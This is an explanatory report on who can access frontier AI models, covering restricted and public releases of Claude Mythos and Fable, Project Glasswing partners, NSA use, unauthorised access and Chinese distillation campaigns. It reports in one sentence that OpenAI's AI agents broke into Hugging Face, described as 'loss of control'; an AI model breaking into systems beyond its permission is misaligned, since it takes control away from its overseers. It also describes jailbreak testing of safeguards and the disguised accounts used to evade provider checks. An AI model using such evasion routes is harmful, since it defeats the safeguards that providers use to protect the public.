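# Who is using the most advanced AI systems, and who can tell

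## Four things an outsider might not know about an advanced AI system

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest that any developer has reached so far. A few companies train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model's weights, and these companies do not publish the weights of their best models. The weights are stored on computers in data centres, and people use the model remotely, by typing into an app or having their own software send it text.

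Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) gives an early example. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it held back another model that had reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. The public would not get that model for months. People knew it existed and knew one thing it could do, but they had little way of finding out what else it could do or who was using it.

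The question of who has the most advanced AI involves four questions: whether there is a stronger model than the ones on sale, what it can do, who has access to it, and which model answers a given request. Answering one seldom answers the others.

### Public, restricted and internal

In a public release, anyone who accepts the terms and pays can use the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 this way on 9 June 2026, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In a restricted release, the developer or a government chooses which organisations may use the model and sets the terms. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on the same day at the same price, but only to a small group, at first through Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software.

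Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without any outside release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because the model is already doing useful work within the company. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, built to comply with any request. They may also connect the model to private code and let it start training runs, permissions that a customer's chatbot does not have.

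A company usually has a model for months before releasing it to the public. The same model can also be in use inside the company, by selected partners and by the public at the same time. By June 2026, Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5 extensively, its testers had worked with a helpful-only version, selected partners had Mythos 5, and the public had Fable 5, which runs on the same weights.

Access can change while the model stays the same. After a US export control order of 12 June, Anthropic switched off both models for every user. On 26 June it began restoring Mythos 5 to a set of approved US organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to a source cited by The Indian Express. OpenAI said the same day that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and had shared their details with the authorities.

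### What each observer normally sees

The table lists the four questions for each of four observers. "Ordinary user" includes a business that builds the model into its own software. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

| Observer | Does a stronger model exist? | What can it do? | Who has access? | Which model answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Only if the developer announces it | Own experience of public models, published scores | Own account only | A label that the provider supplies |
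| Outside researcher or journalist | Announcements, leaks, staff who talk | Own tests of public models; system cards for the rest | Partners that come forward or that the developer names | The label, plus statistical tests over many answers |
| Regulator | What developers report or volunteer | Mostly summaries, sometimes tests before release | Any list it approves itself, otherwise what developers report | Usually the same label |
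| The developer | Its own models; rivals' models only as an outsider | Its own tests | Accounts, but not always the people behind them | Its own servers' records |

Regulators know less about a company's internal AI systems than many readers would expect. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it, so a regulator learns something even if the developer says nothing. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of this information. Regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them.

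Outside researchers can sometimes learn more when a developer invites them in. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that would assess its models from inside. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo's access covers some models that OpenAI has not released. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. The assessors' findings about unreleased models therefore depend partly on what OpenAI shows them.

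### How a request reaches a model

Most business use of frontier models goes through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. One exchange goes roughly as follows.

1. The customer opens an account with the provider and gets an API key, a secret string of characters.
2. The customer's software sends the provider a request containing the key, the name of the model it wants and the text of the conversation so far.
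3. The provider's computers check the key and match it to an account. A classifier, an automated check that flags requests or answers in a sensitive category, may examine the text.
4. The provider's software passes the text to a model. It may first add instructions of its own that the customer does not see.
5. The model produces an answer, and the provider's software returns it together with some bookkeeping: an identification number, a count of tokens, and a field headed "model".

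In a sample exchange from Anthropic's older documentation, the request specifies a dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and contains a short greeting. The text of the reply includes the name Claude but no version. The exact version is in the reply's "model" field, which the provider fills in and the customer takes on trust.

The two names can differ for legitimate reasons. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the app passes it to a weaker model, at launch Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. This is a fallback. Through the API the default is different: the provider blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer of the customer's software has asked for an automatic fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a further wrinkle. After one fallback, Anthropic's servers remember for about an hour which model took over, and later requests in that conversation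 that allow fallback can go straight to it. Such a reply lacks the usual marker of a handover, so the customer's software has to read the "model" field and the usage record to notice. (One Fable 5 safeguard, against use in building competing models, did not work in this visible way at first.)

Government testers read the same kind of label. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by voluntary agreement with developers, publishes testing software called Inspect. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect records which model produced each answer. The switch happens on Anthropic's servers, so the record can be no more accurate than what those servers report.

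Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested four openly available models and compressed versions of them, with 500 identity questions to each. At most, the models gave a family name and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. They answered questions about size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. An instruction before the question telling a model that it was a different one generally changed its answer. In the adversarial tests of *STEMMA* (2026), models that misidentified their developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

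Style is weak evidence too, because models with similar designs or training can behave very much alike, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes. But *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that uses forty one-word answers to pick the right model from 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. A person who has received only one email or one piece of code can't use this method, because it requires asking the model the forty questions and having reference answers from the candidates. Nobody outside can collect those reference answers for a model kept in-house.

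It is even harder to identify the user from the text. According to Anthropic's documentation, the key authenticates an account, and each key belongs to a workspace within that account. A whole department may share a workspace, and a thief can use a stolen key. When someone copies an answer out of the reply, the identifying data that came with it is left behind. The developer can check its own records, and Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse, but those records first identify an account.

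*KBF* (2026) deals with relay services, which sell access to other companies' models and decide where each request goes. The buyer cannot directly verify which model is answering, and the developer may see only the relay's account.

### One model under two names

A restricted AI model and a public one can be the same underlying model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights. They have separate names in the API but the same specifications and price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) attributes the difference to the safety classifiers, which only Fable 5 has. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported a single underlying model. Customers cannot confirm that the weights are the same because they never receive them.

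How much the two products differ in practice depends on the subject. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions, and Anthropic considers the products effectively equal in those sessions. When the cybersecurity classifiers are triggered, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8. Most biology and chemistry requests also went to Opus 4.8.

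An outsider who knows that someone has Mythos 5 may still not know which safeguards apply, because the same weights came with at least three sets of limits. Glasswing partners got the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. For selected biology researchers, Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

Its successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also share identical weights with each other, and Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses and is open to every Claude Enterprise customer. Those customers benefit from Mythos 5.1 but cannot send it requests of their own choosing, so a list of organisations with direct access would leave them out.

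The capability gap is the difference between what the best model anyone has can do and what the best publicly available model can do. It varies by task, so one number cannot express it. Between two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the gap was close to nothing for most office work and programming. For hacking, it was roughly the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 was far ahead in Anthropic's tests of exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack). If some company had a stronger model internally, the gap would be wider, and outsiders would not see it.

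This kind of gap lasts only as long as the safeguards that maintain it work. Before Fable 5 launched, outside hackers in a reward programme spent more than 1,000 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the safeguards. UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests. Anyone who found one could get much of Mythos 5's hacking ability from a product on open sale. A developer can also narrow the gap deliberately by loosening a classifier, as with Fable 5.1, which allows every user to search source code for vulnerabilities.

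### Who needs to know

A bank deciding how quickly to repair old software needs some idea of which AI systems its attackers can use. Delaney and Acharya use the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance inside an AI company and its public release. During that time, security firms with early access could find and fix weaknesses. The buffer is much less useful if an attacker already has the model, so defenders need to know who has access to a model as well as what it can do.

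Companies without access worry that a rival may be using a better tool, and that they may have no way to find out or to learn how to get it themselves. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech organisation, told reporters of the US government's choice of companies for Mythos 5: "No one knows how these companies are picked". The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found similar confusion over the government's wider programme of trusted partners, the organisations it accepts as early users of restricted models. Investors have an interest too, since Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public.

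Governments also use advanced AI systems. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist. That dispute became public, but a legislature cannot ask how an agency uses a model if it does not know the agency has one.

Regulators may not know where to look. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in a proposed US federal law that would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights. Officials would first have to know which company to ask, and a company that uses its system only internally gives them no reason to ask. It could run such a system for years before a whistleblower or a release revealed it. Incidents sometimes show regulators where to look. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's AI agents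 had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Attorney General Rob Bonta described that widely reported breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

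## Claude Mythos Preview and its unnamed users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026. It described what the model could do, published test results and said it had no plans to sell the model to the public. It also said several dozen organisations were already using the model, but named only a few.

Anthropic had accidentally revealed the model's existence a few weeks earlier, in March, by making a draft blog post public, and Fortune broke the story (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The draft described the model as far ahead of any other in hacking ability. Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Okta and several other security companies fell by 5% to 11% after Fortune's report.

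### Why Anthropic restricted the model

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't know about yet. Anthropic reported in its launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Without human steering, the model found nearly all of the ones that Anthropic described in detail. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

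Such a model helps attackers as well as defenders, so Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to use it first. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. One week later, it put Fable 5 on open sale with its new classifiers in place.

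### What partners received and how

Project Glasswing gave its partners the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws, testing finished programs without seeing the source code, and penetration testing (attacking their own systems to find weaknesses). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Mythos 5 later cost. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

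Partners could reach the model through Anthropic's API or through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says that Amazon offered the model in one region, Northern Virginia, to organisations on an "allow-list", and that AWS account teams contacted those chosen. Other organisations could not tell which of their competitors had been contacted. Maintainers of open-source software, however, could apply for access through a separate Anthropic programme.

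This arrangement also meant that AWS had to know which of its customers were on the access list, and Google and Microsoft presumably knew the same about theirs. Google also develops frontier models, so a direct competitor of Anthropic may have known more than the public did about who was using Mythos Preview.

### How many organisations had it

Anthropic's launch list has twelve organisations, including Anthropic itself. Of the eleven outside organisations, three are cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four make hardware (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), two sell security products (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), and the other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said it had also given access to "over 40" more organisations that build or maintain critical software, but it did not name them. By these figures, more than 50 outside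 organisations had access to the model, and nearly four in five of them were unnamed.

Press reports gave different numbers. Axios' *Scoop* of 19 April on the National Security Agency put the total at around 40, of which Anthropic had announced 12. That would leave only 28 unnamed. Axios most likely mistook the 40 additional organisations for the whole group and counted Anthropic as one of its own partners. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave a figure of approximately 50 partners, which fits the company's launch post better.

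Press counts differed more after the June expansion. Anthropic announced about 150 new organisations, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) gave a total of about 200. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026) took the same announcement to mean 150 in total. Anthropic's wording supports Bloomberg's figure. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model, so even the figure of 200 does not show how many were using it. Outsiders could not tell how many had met the requirements, or when.

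### Who identified the partners

Bloomberg reported that Anthropic declined to name the organisations in the June group. Anthropic said they came from more than 15 countries and from industries including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Some names still came out within days. The day before the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) named the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, citing people familiar with the matter. Financial News (2026) relayed a longer list that the Financial Times had obtained from its own sources. Other users announced their access themselves or had a government announce it for them. They include a South Korean agency, reported in Inshorts' *South Korea gets access to Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity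 model*, and the British telecoms company BT, reported in Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026).

| Organisation | Who made its access public | When |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven outside launch partners | Anthropic | 7 April |
| National Security Agency (US) | Unnamed sources, to Axios | 19 April |
| Cloudflare | Anthropic | 22 May |
| ENISA | Unnamed sources, to Bloomberg | 1 June |
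| NATO, Okta, Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom | Unnamed sources, to the Financial Times | Early June |
| Korea Internet & Security Agency | South Korea's science ministry | June |
| BT | BT | By 10 June |

The table lists 21 organisations, roughly a tenth of the 200 or so that had the model or an invitation to use it. Other partners may have announced their involvement with less publicity. Anonymous sources identified seven of the 21, and Anthropic had named only twelve.

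The Financial Times also listed fourteen countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. Adding the United States and Britain would make sixteen, which fits Anthropic's "more than 15". Knowing the country may not help much in identifying the users. For India, Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported only that a small number of undisclosed organisations had access.

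### The National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect US government systems. It is part of the Department of Defense, which in February had moved to stop doing business with Anthropic and to make its suppliers do the same. The department called the company a "supply chain risk", a formal label for a supplier it considers a danger to national security, and the two were in court over the label.

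On 19 April Axios reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview regardless. One of them said use of the model was also spreading within the department. One source said the NSA was among the users Anthropic had not named. Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model.

Nobody confirmed the story on the record. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not respond. Reuters' *US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) repeated the report but said Reuters could not immediately verify it. Reuters had also contacted Anthropic, the NSA and the Defense Department outside business hours and received no immediate reply.

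The public evidence in April came from two anonymous people speaking to one news outlet, but later articles could make it look firmer than it was. By 1 May, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) stated as fact that the NSA was one of 40 organisations with access, and added that the agency had reportedly been looking for flaws in Microsoft software.

More substantial evidence came in June, when The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relayed a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, meaning breaking into other people's networks. Anthropic had reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. The Decoder mentioned China and Iran as possible targets and said it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations.

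On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that NSA chief Joshua Rudd had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reported that this was a controlled exercise by Anthropic and the NSA. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, an unnamed US official confirmed to the Associated Press that Anthropic had run tests with US intelligence agencies, but said that finding a vulnerability within hours did not mean the model could exploit it in that time. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that no government agency had publicly confirmed Warner's claim.

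Warner's statement came 53 days after the Axios story. It is good evidence that the NSA and Anthropic had tested the model together, but not that the agency used Mythos against foreign networks, a claim that still rested on the Financial Times' sources. On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency had lost access to the newer model. The export-control order of 12 June was also in force by then, which makes it harder to tell how much of the loss came from the older dispute.

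A careful reader of the launch post would not have guessed any of this. Anthropic had described the unnamed group as organisations that build or maintain critical software, and said the purpose was defence. The post did mention "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, but that doesn't suggest engineers were inside the agency. The NSA may have received the model under an agreement separate from Glasswing. Outsiders couldn't check that without the list or the contract.

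### Other agencies in the United States and Britain

Parts of the US government were also poorly informed. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* describes agencies asking the White House budget office whether they were allowed to use Mythos, and the office replying by email that it was looking into the question.

Two days after the NSA story, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no access to the model. CISA is the main US agency for civilian cyber defence, and security teams at power plants and banks look to it for warnings about threats. An Anthropic official had said that the company briefed CISA on what the model could do, but Axios had to rely on two anonymous sources to establish that the agency did not have the model itself. Spokespeople for CISA and Anthropic declined to comment.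 Utilities could easily have assumed that CISA had access, because Anthropic had so publicly presented the model as a tool for protecting critical infrastructure.

In Britain, the NSA's counterparts said openly that they had access through UK AISI. UK AISI also reported, as Anthropic noted in May, that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks.

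Disclosure was easier for the British agencies because testing models is UK AISI's public job and its parent department was not arguing in court that the supplier was dangerous. The British statements also show only who had access to the model, not whether an intelligence agency used it for anything besides testing.

### What users reported doing with it

Anthropic had promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Its progress report of 22 May, 45 days after launch, gives the fullest account of how partners used the model. Most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software, and together they had found more than ten thousand.

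The results from a few named organisations are public. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Neither was on the April list. Anthropic called Cloudflare a partner but grouped Mozilla with outside testers, so it is unclear whether Mozilla counts towards the 50.

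Other examples were vaguer. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic presented both as signs of faster patching in the industry, without saying how much of the change came from Mythos Preview. It also said the model had helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer at "one of our Glasswing partner banks". JPMorganChase was the only bank on the launch list, so the plural "banks" means that at least one other bank had the model and that its customers had no way of knowing.

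Anthropic gave much fuller figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high- or critical-severity. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 such bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75.

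In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, objected that almost no vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect said "trust us". He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. On this point Anthropic could cite outside testers, including UK AISI and the security firm XBOW, which called the model a significant step up on its own test of web attacks. Anthropic explained the low number of patches by saying that maintainers were overloaded, many reports were recent, and some repairs happen without a public notice.

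Schneier's complaint about details is harder to answer. Outsiders can eventually check a bug in an open-source project against the public code, but the partners' ten thousand findings are harder to verify because most of the partners are anonymous and much of their code is private.

### Reasons for keeping the names private

Anthropic did not explain why it left the names out of either announcement. Security is the most persuasive explanation. If most partners had hundreds of serious flaws in their software, naming a partner would alert attackers to its flaws, some of them not yet repaired. Attackers would also know whose accounts could give them access to the model, and some people did get into Mythos without permission.

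This argument is stronger for some partners than for others. Anthropic named Microsoft, Apple and Google, which attackers already target constantly and which have large security teams. A water company or hospital supplier has more to lose from publicity, and the June expansion added many organisations from those industries.

Commercial confidentiality is another plausible reason. Customers normally decide whether to announce a supplier, as BT did. A listed company might also worry about its share price, given how security stocks had reacted to news that the model existed.

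Intelligence agencies have a further reason for secrecy, because their operations are classified. But in the NSA's case, secrecy also spared the government some embarrassment. Axios pointed out that the military was expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while telling a court that those tools threatened national security. The judge and Congress had a legitimate interest in knowing this, and the government could have disclosed that the NSA used the model without revealing the agency's targets.

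Secrecy mainly harms people who depend on the unnamed organisations. A hospital can't tell whether the company that wrote its records software has scanned it with Mythos Preview unless that company chooses to answer. Outsiders also can't compare the partners with Anthropic's stated criterion, that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people, to judge whether Anthropic chose well.

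Most of the security argument is also temporary, because it weakens once a partner has repaired its software. Anthropic already had a policy of publishing vulnerabilities 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one came sooner. On launch day, it published cryptographic hashes for many of the flaws. Each hash was a short code computed from a flaw's details that would later let anyone confirm Anthropic had not changed them. Anthropic set no date for publishing the partners' names and offered no hash of the list.

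On 6 October Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into "Specialized Access", the top tier of its expanded Cyber Verification Program. Security teams can apply to any of the program's three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's notice did not name the members it was moving.

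## Users the developer did not know it had

A complete list of Project Glasswing's partners would not have included everyone who was using Claude Mythos Preview. On 21 April 2026, two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model without Anthropic's approval since the day it was announced.

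An access list names the organisations that a developer has accepted, but requests can also come from those organisations' contractors, the customers of their products, and outsiders using someone else's account. Much of what the public knows about such users comes from reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 about those they had caught.

### A group with Mythos Preview from launch day

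Bloomberg relied on documents and on a person familiar with the matter, who feared reprisal and asked for anonymity. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used a channel on Discord, a chat service, to collect information about unreleased AI models. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. This is stronger evidence than the anonymous claims behind the first story about the National Security Agency, but reporters watching the demonstration would still have had to trust an on-screen label to know which model was answering.

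One member of the group, who did contract work for Anthropic, appears to have helped the others get access to the model. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the group used it to build simple websites and not for cyberattacks. Bloomberg's source also said that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

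Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems. It did not say how many people had used the model, for how long or for what. As of November, Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation, so outsiders still can't say when the access ended.

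Anthropic may have learned of the group from the reporters. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that the group still had access at the time of the story. Anthropic's statement also referred to a report of access, not to a discovery of its own. The company may have already known about the group and been watching it, but nothing it said suggests so.

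David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. His figure is a guess but a reasonable one, since an average of 40 people at each of about 50 partners would make 2,000. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access to the model, arguing only that a Discord group had done so. The group's success is good evidence that Anthropic's controls had a weak point, but not that anyone else found it.

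### Chinese developers and their disguised accounts

In distillation, a developer sends a strong AI model a large number of tasks, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers in bulk has to hide who it is or get them from someone else.

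In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation attacks on Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the three had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in total, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven developers, including the original three.

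| Developer | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Hundreds in February's report, 5,380 in September's |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
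| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | – | – |

A dash means Anthropic gave no separate figure. The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times February's total. Some of that increase may come from better detection, and the periods differ, so the real growth in distillation could have been smaller or larger.

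A developer's account records can miss a company that trains on its model's answers. Anthropic reported that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The applications and routing services that handled those conversations had logged and sold them. A company that buys such transcripts doesn't have to send Claude the questions itself, and the people whose conversations it buys may never find out.

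OpenAI has made similar accusations. In a memo to the House of Representatives' China committee on 12 February, it accused DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get round its defences, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). In a passage reprinted by The News, OpenAI described accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" that reached its models through third-party routers, which pass requests along and can hide their origin. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation too (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee in written testimony that Google and xAI had also made such accusations.

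All the campaigns in Anthropic's September report targeted models on general sale. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. That counts in favour of restricted release, which leaves a developer far fewer accounts to watch. But Anthropic can report only the attempts it noticed, and it seems to have missed the Discord group for two weeks. Zhipu tried to distil the hacking ability of Fable, the public version of Mythos. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up because of the safeguards and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model.

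### How the developers traced the accounts

A single request rarely reveals a distiller. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any business might send that prompt, but it looks suspicious when hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Investigators next have to connect the accounts with each other. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times, as if someone were spreading one large job across them. To then connect the cluster to a company, Anthropic used IP addresses (the network addresses that requests come from), request metadata (the technical information that accompanies a request), and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

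Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the traffic with the company's public product plans. It caught that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic claimed "high confidence" in its attributions in both reports. The link to named staff is persuasive if Anthropic read its records correctly, but the timing of a product launch would be weak evidence on its own. Some claims about motive are less well supported. In September Anthropic said MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. Anthropic inferred that the purpose was to harvest conversations, partly because the service offered no Chinese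 models, not even MiniMax's own. But a company that only wanted to make money from customers in China might also leave out Chinese models.

Outsiders can't check any of this against Anthropic's logs. Anthropic competes with the accused companies, and it used its February post to argue that distillation strengthens the case for US export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. Its account has some outside support. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory about "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. MeriTalk reported that the advisory named six of them and described billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies may have drawn on the developers' data, so the advisory may not be independent. Unlike Anthropic's list, theirs includes StepFun but not Xiaomi or SenseTime.

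Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Its findings, in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, support the claim that Chinese companies and universities train AI models on American models' answers, but they don't show how many fraudulent accounts any company ran. Reuters also noted that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, so even 151 million exchanges would not mean that Alibaba now has a model equal to Claude.

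The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported in June that Alibaba had not responded to questions about a letter in which Anthropic accused the company. It quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and said the whole industry uses distillation. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied the accusations and said Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

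Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks with US officials in July, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. Distillation is common and is not illegal in itself, but their defence does not address Anthropic's complaint that these companies used false identities to get round its terms and regional restrictions.

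### What a developer can see of its customers

When a customer opens an account, the developer normally gets an email address, a payment method and a network address, all of which a determined user can disguise. Anthropic found that Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Most of Moonshot's accounts appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. These details are more useful when the developer compares many accounts and finds that they share a card or a connection.

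A developer can also ask for proof of identity. Anthropic's systems can require it when they detect signs of unauthorised resale or use from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, and the company bans accounts that fail the check. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

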